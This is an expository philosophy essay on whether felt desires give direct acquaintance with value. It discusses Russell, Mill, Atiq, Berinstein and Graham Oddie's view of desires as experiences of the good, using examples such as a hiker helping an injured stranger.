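# Desires as a source of acquaintance with value

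## What it means to know value through desire

Some philosophers hold that in wanting something a person can be directly aware of its value, much as she is aware of a rose's colour when she looks at it. The claim belongs to both the theory of knowledge, since it is about how anyone could find out what is good, and the philosophy of mind, since it depends on what a desire is. Its main living defenders are Graham Oddie and Mark Johnston, who develop it in different ways.

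A hiker finds a stranger beside the path with a broken leg, works out from how he looks that he is in pain, and at once wants to help him. Philosophers who speak of acquaintance claim that she learns something from this desire that she did not learn from looking, because in wanting to help she is aware of the goodness of helping. This is a bolder claim than that the desire only gets her moving, that it shows her she is the sort of person who wants to help, or that helping now seems good to her, which leaves open whether it is.

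### Knowing a thing and knowing a truth about it

"Acquaintance" is Bertrand Russell's term for direct awareness of something, without inferring it or relying on known truths about it. In his 1912 chapter *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, his example is the colour of his table. When he looks at the table, he is aware of a particular shade. The truths that the shade is brown and rather dark add to what he knows *about* it, but they don't make him know the shade itself any better. Someone who had never seen the table could learn both truths from a letter and would still lack Russell's direct awareness of the shade.

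Russell thought that he knew the table, by contrast, only by description, as whatever physical object causes these appearances of colour, shape and hardness. Knowledge by description always rests on some known truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* gives the example of Jack the Ripper, whom people can think of only as whoever committed certain atrocities in London in 1888.

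The hiker could know by description that helping is good. She might remember a teacher telling her so, or reason that suffering is bad, that a splint would lessen it, and that a splint is therefore worth making. Neither would acquaint her with the value of helping. Defenders of acquaintance with value think she can be aware of that value in a way more like how Russell saw the brown.

Russell did not claim that desires acquaint people with value. He listed the things people are acquainted with as sense data, things remembered, the events of one's own mind, general ideas such as whiteness, and probably the self. Desires are on the list as *objects* of awareness. When he desires food, he may notice that he desires it. Similarly, if the hiker notices her desire to help, she learns something about her own mind. The claim about value concerns what she is aware of in having the desire, whether or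 not she notices that she has it. McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, draws the same distinction with the case of Ruth, a passenger with aching legs on a long flight who wants to stretch them and immediately judges that she has a reason to. McCormack stresses that Ruth's judgement rests on the desire itself, not on her introspective awareness of it.

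According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acquaintance differs from thought in two ways. Being acquainted with something does not involve making a judgment about it or applying a concept to it. Acquaintance is also a real relation, which means that both the person and the thing they are acquainted with must exist. People can have beliefs about a city that never existed, but they cannot be acquainted with it, just as they cannot kick a ball that is not there.

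Philosophers in Russell's tradition turned that second feature into a test, on which you are not acquainted with an object if you could be in the very same state without the object existing. Since a vivid dream might be just like seeing a table, most of them denied that we are acquainted with tables, other minds or future events, and limited acquaintance to conscious experiences and their qualities. By that test, desire does not seem to acquaint the hiker with value, because she could surely feel the same pull towards a man who was only pretending to be hurt. Not everyone accepts the test. Johnston has argued that people can be acquainted with physical objects in perception, and anyone who wants to say that the hiker is acquainted with the value of something outside her own mind will need to resist the test in a similar way. The next section covers whether acquaintance counts as knowledge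 at all.

### Felt desires and bare urges

Not everything we call wanting is plausibly an awareness of value. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of the word and opens with a case from Justin Gosling. A man has worked all morning and longs to go for a walk. Then a note arrives from a friend who is deeply depressed. The man looks at the fine day outside and, with a sinking heart, goes to sit with his friend. Later he says that he did not want to visit his friend at all. A listener might object that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted to visit his friend more than he wanted to walk.

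Both seem to be right, and Heathwood concludes that "want" is ambiguous. In the *behavioural* sense, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. A person wants, in this sense, to do whatever she freely does, and she wants one thing more than another if she would choose it over the other. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, to want something is to find it appealing and to view the prospect of it with some pleasure or enthusiasm. The more it appeals to her, the more she wants it. The man wanted the visit only in the behavioural sense.

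This report uses **felt desire** for wanting in which the object strikes the subject as attractive, which Johnston calls "affective desire". Heathwood argues that the affective part of such a desire is part of how the person relates to the object, and not a feeling added to a disposition to act. This matters for acquaintance because a feeling that merely accompanied the disposition would give the hiker no more awareness of the value of helping than a headache would, whereas an attraction that is itself a way of being related to what she wants could turn out to be awareness.

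At the other extreme is the **bare urge**, a disposition to pursue something when nothing about it strikes the subject as attractive. The standard example is Warren Quinn's Radio Man, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He does not want to hear music or break the silence, and he sees no good in a radio's being on. John Stuart Mill had noticed something similar a century earlier in people who look over a precipice and feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off.

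Radio Man is a problem for anyone who thinks that every disposition to act reveals value, but defenders of acquaintance can exclude bare urges from their claim. Gosling's reluctant visitor also falls outside it, because he feels no attraction to the visit, though he may well *judge* that it is the right thing to do and could explain why. Only felt desires remain as candidates, and the hiker's desire to help, as described in the case, is one of them.

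### Two claims about desire

If acquaintance is a relation to something that exists, nobody can be acquainted with value unless value exists. Acquaintance doesn't require that the thing exist independently of the person, since people are acquainted with their pains, which exist only because they feel them. But philosophers in this debate usually accept **value realism**, the view that some things are good or bad whether or not anyone desires them or believes them to be so. For a realist, relieving the stranger's pain would be good even if the hiker had felt nothing and walked on. If realism is true, a person's desires can match what is good, but the person can also want something worthless or feel no desire for something good.

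Two claims about desire now need careful wording, because they sound alike and much of the later argument turns on the difference.

- **The appearance thesis:** to desire something is for it to seem good, where the seeming may be false.
- **The acquaintance thesis:** some felt desires are awareness of value itself, which therefore must be there.

Oddie's "value appearance view" is a version of the appearance thesis. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) summarises it with the example of Juliet, whose longing for Kyoto is the same thing as Kyoto appearing good to her. On this view, she can long for Kyoto without believing that it is good, and without it actually being good. Johnston defends the acquaintance thesis. Wedgwood (2001), a critic, writes in *Sensing values?* that Johnston thinks people in certain affective states, under favourable conditions, "literally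 sense" that things have objective values.

A related but looser idea, the *guise of the good*, is that a person represents whatever she desires as good in some respect. It doesn't specify the kind of representation. *Desiring Under the Proper Guise* (Milona and Schroeder 2023) states a close relative of this idea, on which the representation can be either an appearance or a judgement. Defenders of the appearance thesis specifically mean a seeming, which can persist when the person judges otherwise.

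The two theses differ in how they explain mistaken desires. Suppose the man beside the path is an unhurt actor in a mountain-rescue exercise, and the hiker wants to help him just as urgently as before. The appearance thesis can easily explain this case. Relieving his pain seemed good to her, but he had no pain to relieve, so the appearance was false, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. But her desire cannot have been awareness of the value of relieving his pain, since there was no such value. A defender of the acquaintance thesis has to say that she was in some other state, which she could not tell apart from awareness at the time.

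McCormack holds that a desire is either an awareness of value or an illusion of value, and that these differ in kind however similar they feel. He traces both to a capacity to discriminate value, which works properly in awareness and malfunctions in illusion.

The hiker's mistake starts with a mistake about the facts. McCormack borrows an example from Donald Davidson of a desire that goes wrong even though the person knows the facts. Ruth wants to drink a can of paint, although she knows that it tastes awful and will make her sick. If value does not depend on desire, she can want to drink the paint when there is nothing good about drinking it. But in McCormack's telling, the desire baffles Ruth, and she regards the prospect as utterly undesirable. Drinking the paint may not even *seem* good to her, in which case she is closer to Radio Man than to someone under an illusion.

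The acquaintance thesis claims more about a single desire than the appearance thesis does. If the hiker's desire is only an appearance, she has some evidence that helping is good, but she might learn something that outweighs it. If her desire is awareness, the goodness of helping is part of her situation, and she could not be in that state without it. However, the acquaintance thesis covers only some felt desires, while the appearance thesis covers every desire. A person could also accept the appearance thesis and think that nothing is good, as long as she held that all the seemings are false.

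Both theses have rivals. Some philosophers hold that desire creates value, or at least creates reasons to act, so that the hiker has a reason to help because she wants to. Others hold that her desire to help is only a motivation and gives her no view of what is good. According to Lauria and Deonna, this has been the majority position since Hume.

### Mill's appeal to desire

Philosophers connected desire with the good in different ways long before Oddie and Johnston. Moauro (2025) argues in *Desire in Spinoza's Value Epistemology* that, for Spinoza, desire is a source of justification for value judgements and also has a role in the nature of value itself. Mill, in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism*, used desire as evidence of what is good.

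Mill argued that nobody can prove an ultimate end by reasoning, just as nobody can prove the first premises of knowledge. For matters of fact, people can appeal directly to their senses and inner consciousness. He asked what faculty lets people recognize ends, and answered by comparing desire to sight and hearing. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he argued, the fact that people desire a thing is "the sole evidence it is possible to produce" that it is desirable. People desire their own happiness, so happiness is a good.

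Introductions such as 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) present a standard complaint about this passage. "Visible" means *able to be seen*, so anything that someone sees is visible. But "desirable", in the sense that Mill needs, means *worth desiring*, and the fact that people desire something shows that they can desire it but not that they should. A note in Millgram's *Mill's Proof* (2000) lists Bradley, Moore and Russell among the early critics.

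Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, draws on earlier commentators to rebuild the step so that it survives the complaint. If someone desires a thing, it appears desirable to her. How things appear is normally some evidence of how they are, though other evidence may defeat it. So her desire is some evidence that the thing is desirable. The comparison with sight also needs revising, since a thing someone sees does not "appear visible". Orsi suggests that calling a thing visible implies that it is really there. Mill would then be arguing from what looks real to what is real, and likewise from what appears desirable to what is desirable.

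This is a respectable argument, but Orsi acknowledges its limits. It no longer treats desire as conclusive evidence, and it doesn't show that desire is the *sole* evidence. It is also unclear whether Mill believed the first premise, since he never states it outright. Orsi draws it from a later passage in the chapter, where Mill treats desiring a thing, finding it pleasant and thinking it desirable as the same fact. In the same chapter, Mill distinguishes desire, which he calls a state of "passive sensibility", from will, the active phenomenon that can continue by habit after the desire has gone. This is fairly close to Heathwood's distinction and suggests that Mill had felt desire in mind as the evidence.

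In *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good*, Boone (2025) proposes a bolder, literal reading of Mill's answer to the question of which faculty lets people know ultimate ends. On this reading, the faculty is desire, or something very like it, and it relates to the good as the five senses relate to the physical world. Like any faculty, it can err. A person who finds that a selfish desire was mistaken is like someone who corrects a first impression by looking more closely.

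Other scholars do not go this far. According to Boone, D. D. Raphael holds that a desire is only the experience of having a preference and so is not evidence of a moral fact. Roger Crisp accepts that desire conveys information about what is good but, if Boone has understood him, thinks we recognize goodness through a separate sensitivity to what makes things good.

Even on Boone's reading, it is not clear that Mill held anything as strong as the acquaintance thesis. Calling eyesight a faculty does not settle whether people who see are in direct contact with objects or have appearances from which they form beliefs, and calling desire a faculty leaves the same question open about value. The acquaintance thesis also requires value to exist, and Mill offers little help here. Boone counts Mill as a realist about morality but concedes that Mill is not clear enough on the point. Boone also concedes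 that in the *System of Logic* Mill separates statements of what is from statements of what should be so sharply that, strictly speaking, he has no room for a statement that something *is* good. Boone borrows the missing account of goodness from Aristotle and Boethius.

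## Is acquaintance a kind of knowledge?

Even if the hiker is acquainted with the goodness of helping, it doesn't follow that she knows anything. Most philosophers treat knowledge as true, well-supported belief, with practical skill as the one possible exception, and she may have no belief about helping when she first feels the desire. On that view, acquaintance might give her a good basis for knowledge without being knowledge.

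Atiq (2021), in *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value*, disagrees. He argues that anyone acquainted with a quality, such as the redness of an apple or the pain of a headache, already knows it, whatever they believe about it or can do as a result. He puts little weight on people saying "I know Barcelona" or "I know grief", since such talk covers many different relations. His main claim is that acquaintance, like knowledge, is valuable for its own sake to anyone who wants to understand the world, even when it leads to no further discovery.

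### Eden and Mary

His first argument borrows a thought experiment from David Chalmers. In Chalmers's Garden of Eden, everything looks as it does here, but when an apple looks red, the redness is simply there on its surface, present to whoever looks. No light waves or brain processes come in between, and the apple has no hidden structure. Many people feel that Eden's inhabitants are better off than we are as knowers. Chalmers explains this by saying that our experience presents the world as Edenic, which misleads us but would not mislead them.

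Atiq doubts this. An apple's look doesn't rule out a hidden structure behind its colour, and people in Eden might reasonably but wrongly suppose that gods or spirits caused the order they saw. Eden also keeps its appeal if we assume that apples in our world really are red in just the way they look. Atiq thinks Eden appeals to us because everything there can be known by acquaintance, whereas we know protons only through their effects.

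A critic could say that acquaintance is valuable only because we can't grasp some truths without it, such as the truth that *this* is what red is like. Atiq replies that people in Eden don't know more truths than we do, since we know a great deal about electrons and people in Eden have nothing comparable to know about. Instead, they have fuller contact with their world. Chalmers told Atiq that he agreed that this contact is appealing but questioned whether it should be called "knowledge".

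Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, reports a more down-to-earth case from Johnston. People with blindsight can respond correctly to objects they do not consciously see. Someone whose blindsight was perfectly reliable, and who knew that it was, could know where everything in a room is without seeing any of it. She would still seem to lack something that a person who wants to know the world would want.

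The second argument starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who learns every physical fact about colour inside a black and white room, then leaves and sees something red. Philosophers usually ask what she learns at that moment, but Atiq asks what happens when she goes back inside. She keeps her new beliefs, a name for the shade and the ability to recognise it, but he thinks she no longer has all the knowledge she had while she was looking. He calls this knowledge "elusive" because it lasts in full only as long as the experience does. A belief or a skill should outlast the experience, whereas knowledge that consisted in the acquaintance itself would end when she looked away.

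Mary can still picture red, but Atiq argues that this ability alone does not preserve all of her knowledge. He imagines that she keeps the ability to picture the shade perfectly but does not use it for many years, while an oracle assures her that she still has it. When she finally pictures the shade, she would naturally feel that she had forgotten it. If the ability alone does not preserve all of her knowledge over years, he argues, it does not do so over a few seconds either.

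Another suggestion is that Mary loses the support for a belief. She is justified in believing "this is what red is like" while she looks, but not afterwards. Atiq answers with a case in which her mind splits in two just after she forms the belief. One half stops seeing red but keeps the belief, knowing that it rests on an experience the other half is still having. The belief has the same support as before, but the half that stopped seeing red has surely lost something.

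Both replies treat a difference in what Mary experiences as a difference in what she knows. A critic can say that she has lost a vivid experience but kept all of the knowledge. Atiq's best answer is that the critic probably relied on the same kind of difference earlier, since the contrast between Mary's grey life and her first sight of red convinced people that she had learned something. So the argument should persuade those who think Mary learns something from seeing red, but it is less persuasive for those who don't.

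### Objections from the nature of knowledge

Wilfrid Sellars attacked the "myth of the given", the idea that experience can support beliefs before a person applies any concepts to it. John McDowell developed this point, arguing that our capacities to sort and distinguish things are already at work in experience. Without those capacities, experience hardly seems worth calling knowledge. People can fail to notice a large change in a scene right in front of them, and it is hard to see how being exposed to the change helped them.

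Atiq can accept nearly all of this. He compares acquaintance to a beautiful painting. Perhaps the painting would have no value if nobody could appreciate it, but people value the painting, not the existence of viewers. Similarly, acquaintance may be worth having only for someone who can also think about what she experiences, but the acquaintance would still be what is worth having. This is a good reply, but if a capacity for such thought is required, an animal without it may feel pain and yet know nothing by feeling it.

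Katalin Farkas objects that "knowledge" would cover things of different kinds if it included knowledge of objects. Knowing a fact and knowing how to swim are both successes that a person doesn't have by luck and can take some credit for, but nobody earns credit for seeing red. Atiq replies that knowledge, like pleasure and friendship, would be no less valuable if people didn't have to earn it. He adds that people who love truth tend to love using their senses too, as Aristotle observed, and that facts, skills and acquaintance each help to make the others worth having. He admits that this part of his case is "breezy", and it does move too quickly, since people value many things together that are not of one kind.

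Moss (2025), in *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, reverses the objection by arguing that knowing a fact is a special case of knowing a thing, where the thing known is a fact. If she is right, knowledge of things is the general category, although someone would still have to show that Russell's direct awareness belongs in it. English may also encourage philosophers to expect more unity than there is, because it uses "know" for both kinds of knowing. *The Stalemate between Causal and Constitutive Accounts of Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance* points out that German separates them as *kennen* and *wissen*, and French as *connaître* and *savoir*.

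A harder objection starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that knowledge sets standards for us. *Knowledge-First Epistemology* (Simion 2025), for example, uses knowledge to explain when a belief is justified and when a person may properly assert something. We can ask someone what evidence she has for a belief and criticise her if she has none. But she doesn't have evidence *for* seeing red, and she can't decide to stop seeing it when the evidence changes. A state that simply happens to her does not seem to be an achievement, or something that could meet or fail to meet a standard.

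In 2021, Atiq largely accepted this description. He wrote that we are acquainted with colours and sounds without effort, and suggested only that attention might be needed for the acquaintance to have value. In *The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance* (2026), he makes attention part of acquaintance itself. Attending is something we do, and we can do it for good or bad reasons. A father has reason to listen for his baby and ignore the traffic, and we could fault him if he did the reverse. When he listens for a faint cry, he succeeds if he becomes aware of it. Acquaintance is then success in an activity governed by norms, which is close to the role that knowledge has for belief. Atiq's change of view also fits Kriegel's suspicion, in *What Is Knowledge by Acquaintance?*, that philosophers resist the idea partly because of how Russell conceived it.

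The new account covers less than the old one. A headache that someone forgets during a good conversation is presumably no longer an object of her acquaintance, even if it still hurts a little. The account works well for cases like the one in Gertler's *Renewed Acquaintance* (2012), in which you pinch yourself gently and concentrate on how it feels, but less well for severe pain. The man with the broken leg did not decide to attend to it by weighing his reasons, and he would go on attending to it even if he had excellent reasons to think about something else. Atiq could say that beliefs also respond to reasons without being voluntary. But beliefs usually change when the reasons do, and the man's attention may not.

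### Is the badness of pain something we feel?

So far the examples have mostly been colours, and someone could accept everything Atiq claims about red while denying that anyone is acquainted with value. Pain and pleasure are the most favourable case for acquaintance with value. Stated in full, the argument about pain goes as follows:

1. A person who suffers is acquainted with how her pain feels.
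2. Part of how it feels is its unpleasantness.
3. The unpleasantness of her pain is its badness for her.
4. So she is acquainted with the badness of her pain.
5. So she is aware that her pain is bad.

Few people who believe in acquaintance would reject the opening premise. Pain meets even the strict test Russell's followers used, because nobody could be in the same state without the pain existing.

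The premise about unpleasantness needs more care, because a pain can occur with little or no unpleasantness. Mitchell discusses people with pain asymbolia, who report such pains. They can presumably feel where a pain is and how strong it is, so if the badness of pain is something we feel, it has to lie in the unpleasantness. Carruthers compares two accounts of what unpleasantness is. According to imperativism, it is a command, roughly "less of this!". Receiving a command does not make someone aware that anything is bad, so on this account the argument would fail at this step. Carruthers defends the other account, evaluativism, which says that unpleasantness represents badness without the use of concepts. This is closer to what the argument needs, but representations can be false, so evaluativism alone would support only an appearance of badness, unless a pain is bad simply because it feels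 bad.

*Pain and mere tastes* gives a third account, on which the painfulness of a pain consists in a frustrated desire-like attitude towards a condition of the body. *The Role of Valence in Perception* (2021) extends the idea to other pleasant and unpleasant perceptions. On this account, the sufferer feels that her body is in a state she doesn't want it to be in. If that is also what makes her pain bad, its badness depends on what she wants, and the example doesn't support value realism.

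The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which identifies the unpleasantness of a pain with its badness. A weaker claim, that a pain is bad *because* it is unpleasant, is very plausible but does not support the conclusion. A child can see everything on a signed contract that makes it binding without seeing that it is binding. Similarly, the sufferer could be fully aware of what makes her pain bad without being aware of its badness. In *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, Kinakin lists several features of a pleasant taste: the sweetness of the honey, the pleasantness of tasting it, the motivation to have more, and its being in some sense good for you. These could turn out to be the same thing under different descriptions, but they don't look the same at first.

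If unpleasantness and badness are identical, someone in pain is acquainted with badness, though perhaps only in the way that someone who tastes salt is acquainted with sodium chloride. She could be aware of badness without knowing that it is badness. Concentrating harder on the pain will not tell her whether the two are identical, since two people might agree on every detail of how a toothache feels and still disagree about whether anything is really bad. Anyone who relies on the identity needs to defend it on other grounds, so acquaintance is not what establishes that pain is bad.

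Being aware *that* a pain is bad takes a judgement, and so requires a concept of badness. A baby in pain might be acquainted with something bad but unable to think that it is bad. This is compatible with the claim about acquaintance, which is not supposed to involve judgement, but it means that the sufferer's belief that her pain is bad needs further support.

Atiq thinks that the pain itself supports the belief that pain is bad. If someone is asked how she knows that her shirt is green, "I can see that it is" is a fine answer. If she is asked how she knows that pain is bad, "I feel that it is" sounds as if she has only an opinion, yet she obviously has excellent grounds. Atiq concludes that her evidence is the pain, rather than a fact that she could state. This is his third reason for counting acquaintance as knowledge, because what we know is what we reason from.

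Atiq cites experiments on "moral dumbfounding", in which people condemn some conduct and then cannot explain why. This is thin evidence for his purpose because, as he acknowledges, the experiments concerned conduct that was not obviously harmful, and he knows of none that asked people about the badness of pain. People may also struggle with that question simply because it is such a strange one. In any case, Atiq does not claim that anyone is acquainted with badness. He doubts that we have a special faculty for insight into value and thinks our evidence consists entirely of natural facts and qualities, such as the pain. That makes his position easier to defend but less useful to Oddie or Johnston, since someone can have excellent evidence of a thing without being acquainted with it.

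### Pleasant and unpleasant perceptions

Sofia Berinstein (2025) makes the claim that Atiq avoids. She argues in *Accounting For Tastes*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, that the pleasant or unpleasant side of perception reveals whether things are objectively good or bad for the perceiver. Her examples include the smell of garbage, the pain of a stubbed toe, the taste of chocolate and the touch of sunshine. She rejects both the view that such feelings ascribe value to things, as a judgement would, and the view that they are only attitudes towards what we perceive.

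Berinstein's alternative relies on a principle she calls "inheritance": whether an experience is good or bad for someone depends on whether the things they experience are good or bad for them. The stench of garbage is bad for someone because garbage is bad for them. They are directly aware of this badness by being badly affected, without needing inference or the concept of badness. Animals can therefore be aware of value too, which they might not be on Atiq's account of acquaintance as knowledge.

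Inheritance would fill the gap between how something feels and whether it is bad, but it is a strong principle. Antifreeze is poisonous but can taste sweet. Berinstein thinks it implausible that a pleasant experience could relate someone to a harm unless the experience was faulty, so she presumably has to find a fault in the experience of a person who enjoys the taste. If the experience is faulty only because the liquid is poisonous, inheritance avoids counterexamples but explains little. She would need an independent account of when such experiences are faulty. Phantom limb pain raises a different problem. The pain is severe but the limb isn't there, so it is unclear what object the pain could have inherited its badness from.

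### Empathy with another person's pain

The hiker's desire concerns somebody else's pain. Atiq asks what people who are indifferent to others' suffering have failed to grasp, and he wants an answer that a moral sceptic could accept. He proposes that they lack acquaintance with that suffering, which he takes to consist of a particular pain together with a felt aversion to it. If the hiker could be acquainted with both the man's pain and his aversion to it, she would be averse to his pain herself, because nothing in how an aversion feels marks it as his rather than hers. She would then feel some motivation to stop the pain.

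People who do care about others lack this acquaintance too. Atiq thinks it unlikely that anybody has ever been acquainted with another person's pain. The nearest thing to an exception may be the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are joined by neural tissue and who have howled together at what seemed to be one headache. But after a fall while sledging, Krista said that she felt her sister's pain and that it did not hurt her. Atiq isn't sure what to make of the case. It doesn't refute him, since the connection may have carried the pain without all of the aversion, but it suggests that the aversion is what matters for his argument.

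Ordinary empathy is a substitute for acquaintance with another person's suffering. If the hiker is distressed at the sight of the man, she is acquainted only with her own distress. But Atiq thinks her distress simulates acquaintance with the man's suffering, because it is also hard to bear. She could get rid of it by splinting his leg or by walking on and thinking about something else. Atiq compares walking on to wishful thinking, because in both cases a person turns away from an uncomfortable reality, and he regards staying to help as a kind of intellectual courage.

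It is odd to accuse someone of throwing away knowledge she never had. Atiq replies that in full empathy a person seems to be in touch with the other's pain, and that people whose empathy lacks this quality may have reason to cultivate it, if only to exercise their courage. This is his weakest point, since it recommends imagining a contact that he thinks does not exist. Even if the reply succeeds, the hiker acquires no awareness of value. Her own distress and the aversion in it, rather than the goodness of helping, would explain why she is moved to help.

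### From pain to desire

*Affect, Value, and Objectivity* groups desires for absent things with painful sensations, and suggests that our most basic acquaintance with values comes through feelings of this family. But much of what makes acquaintance plausible for pain is missing from desire. The man's pain is present in him, and it could not exist without somebody feeling it. Atiq quotes Chalmers's point that we can conceive of colours in a world without perceivers, but it is not clear that we can conceive of an ankle being in pain with nobody to feel it. Even the sunshine in Berinstein's example, which is not mental, is present on the perceiver's skin, whereas the thing desired is absent.

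The hiker wants the man to be out of pain, and he isn't yet. If she succeeds, the relief will be in his mind, not hers. Only her desire is present in her mind. She could also be mistaken about the value of what she wants, as she was with the actor, whereas a pain that feels bad is, at least to that extent, bad for the person who has it.

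## Desires as experiences of the good

In *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), Graham Oddie argues that a desire for something is an experience of it as good, much as a rose's looking red to someone is an experience of it as red. He compares desire with sight, which also concerns things outside the mind and can also be mistaken, so his view does not require desires to be as secure against error as pains. Realists about value have often had to suppose that people learn about it through a special kind of intuition. Oddie, who is a realist, thinks they can learn about it through ordinary desires.

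### The puzzle Oddie starts from

Suppose the hiker says of another walker, who went past without stopping, "Helping that man would be good, but he has no desire to help." Nobody would find this strange. But if she said, "Helping that man would be good, but I have no desire to help," we would wonder what she meant. Both remarks make the same claim about the value of helping, so the oddity must have something to do with the person who lacks the desire also being the one who makes the claim. Chappell's (2007) review of the book, also titled *Value, Reality and Desire*, describes three explanations that Oddie considers.

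One is *judgement internalism*, on which nobody judges that a thing is good without having some desire for it. The hiker's judgement would then imply that she has the desire she goes on to deny, but it would imply nothing about what the other walker wants. This explains the asymmetry, but it is awkward for a realist. If people can't make the judgement without the desire, it is tempting to conclude that the judgement merely expresses the desire and doesn't describe anything.

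Another explanation, which Oddie calls the *merit connection*, is that "it is good" implies that the speaker has a reason to desire the thing, whether or not she does. The hiker would then be affirming something that gives her a reason to desire helping while showing no sign of acknowledging that reason, which is also odd. A realist can accept the merit connection, but it does not explain how she found out that helping is worth desiring.

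Oddie prefers an explanation that starts from how people normally come to think that things are good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is odd to say "it is good, but I have no desire for it", and not odd to say the same about somebody else's desires.
2. People normally base beliefs about colours and the like on experience. Someone who believes that a rose is red normally does so because it looks red to her.
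3. In the same way, people normally base beliefs that something is good on experiences of it as good.
4. To experience something as good is to desire it.
5. So a person who says that something is good normally has her own desire for it as her basis, and not anyone else's desire.
6. This is why she puzzles her listeners if she denies having the desire, but not if she says that someone else lacks it.
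7. Since this explains the asymmetry better than the alternatives do, we have some reason to accept steps 3 and 4.

Oddie's explanation separates believing that something is good from experiencing it as good. The experience motivates a person because it is a desire, but the belief need not. Oddie can therefore treat "helping is good" as an ordinary belief that can be true or false, and still explain why people expect motivation to come with it. He assumes, without proving it, that experiencing a thing as good is the same as desiring it, and then points to what this assumption explains.

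Chappell replies that the comparison with colour makes the puzzle seem minor. "The rose is red, but it does not look red to me" is perhaps slightly odder than "the rose is red, but it does not look red to him", but neither is very odd. Anyone who knows a little about how colours work can think of a reason why a red rose might not look red, such as strange lighting. Similarly, people can learn from someone they trust that something is good, and then it isn't puzzling if they believe it is good but don't want it.

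This is right, but it helps Oddie more than it hurts him. "I'm told that Kyoto is wonderful in November, but I have no desire to go" is a normal remark. "It would be good if this pain stopped, but I have no desire for it to stop" would be baffling if the man with the broken leg said it. He seems to have no source for his judgement except his own experience, while the person talking about Kyoto is obviously relying on what others have said. We should expect this difference if Oddie is right, whereas both remarks would sound equally strange if judgement internalism were right. People also have more ways of checking a colour than a value, which may be why the remark about the rose sounds only mildly odd.

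The asymmetry suggests that judgements of value normally rest on felt responses, but it doesn't show that those responses detect anything. "This soup is delicious, but I don't like it" is odd in much the same way, and few people would conclude that the soup is delicious whether or not anyone likes it. The asymmetry also isn't specific to desire. "What she did was admirable, but I feel no admiration for her" sounds strange too, and admiration is an emotion rather than a desire.

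### Desires as evidence

In "Desire and the Good", his chapter in *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), Oddie also argues that people need data about value, and that the data must consist of things seeming good, bad or indifferent. Logic puts some constraints on claims about value, but it isn't enough. For example, if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first must be better than the third. But someone who thinks that nothing is better than anything else satisfies this constraint. As in Orsi's version of Mill's argument, these seemings are *defeasible* evidence, which further information can cancel.

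These seemings can't be beliefs, or they would need support from further beliefs. A white rose looks pink through rose-tinted glasses even to someone who knows she is wearing them. Because its looking pink is not a belief, such an experience can end a chain of justification. Oddie thinks experiences of value have to be like this, and that desires are. A drunk man may want another drink while knowing that drink distorts what he wants. Someone else may believe a critic who says a film is good and have no wish to see it.

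Evidence of this kind can fail completely. Oddie imagines Radiowoman, who, like Quinn's Radio Man, turns on every radio within reach, but does so because a radio's being on seems good to her. A demon has put this desire into her. If she finds out, Oddie says, she should treat it like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Once someone knows about the illusion, the look of the lines gives them no reason to think the lengths differ.

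Most conflicts between desires involve no demon, and a person has to settle them by examining her desires together. Suppose the hiker wants to stay with the injured man, but also wants to go down to the village for help and to walk on to a hut where her friends are waiting. When she compares these options in pairs, staying seems better than going to the village, because the man is frightened of being left alone. Going to the village seems better than going to the hut, because a doctor will come. But going to the hut seems better than staying, because she is imagining a night on the cold ground.

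On Oddie's account, to prefer one thing to another is for it to appear better. So the hiker has three appearances, and they can't all be accurate, because they run in a circle. She could break the circle by reversing any one of them, and each reversal puts a different option at the top:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| The hut over staying | Staying, village, hut |
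| Staying over the village | Village, hut, staying |
| The village over the hut | Hut, staying, village |

She can't use consistency to decide which to choose. She needs some reason to trust one preference less than the others. Suppose she notices that she is tired and chilled, so she eats something and puts on a coat, and the hut no longer seems better than staying. She now has a consistent order with staying at the top. But having the man's face right in front of her may be affecting her too. If she walks round the next bend and thinks about how long he would have to wait for treatment, the village may start to seem better than staying. The order would then be village, staying, hut, which is just as consistent. Her desire for the hut counts for something throughout, since there is something good about being warm.

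Refining a set of desires in this way resembles resolving conflicting observations, except that the hiker has no independent way to measure value, whereas someone who doubts how the Müller-Lyer lines look can measure them. She distrusts preferences she forms when she is cold because they tend not to last, so she is using some of her desires to correct others. If all of them were wrong in the same direction, she could keep refining them without finding out.

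Desires also differ from perceptual appearances in how they respond to evidence. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after someone measures them, but people often stop wanting something when they learn more about it. Alex Gregory argues on these grounds that the comparison with perception makes desires seem less sensitive to evidence than they are. This sensitivity makes refinement easier, but it also makes desires look a little more like beliefs and less like the independent data that Oddie needs.

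Someone could also accept the hiker's procedure but deny that she discovers anything by it. *The Primacy of the Passions* argues that people do not perceive value as they perceive the physical world, and that value consists in the order that reflection imposes on desires. On this view, the hiker could not be wrong about value once her desires were fully refined, whereas a realist would say that her desires could still be mistaken. The example fits both views equally well, so people's ability to refine their desires is not evidence for realism.

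### Disagreement and position

When Ana wants something to happen and Ben wants it not to happen, Oddie thinks that sometimes one of them is wrong, because desires, like perceptions, are fallible. But often neither is wrong, because people experience value from a position. If two trees are the same height, the nearer one looks larger, so two people standing near different trees will disagree about which looks larger without either being mistaken. According to Chappell, Oddie thinks that this explains how value can be the same for everyone while desires vary from person to person. Desires can vary in this way and still give us "a glimpse of value", in Oddie's words, just as eyesight can still inform us about trees when their apparent size varies.

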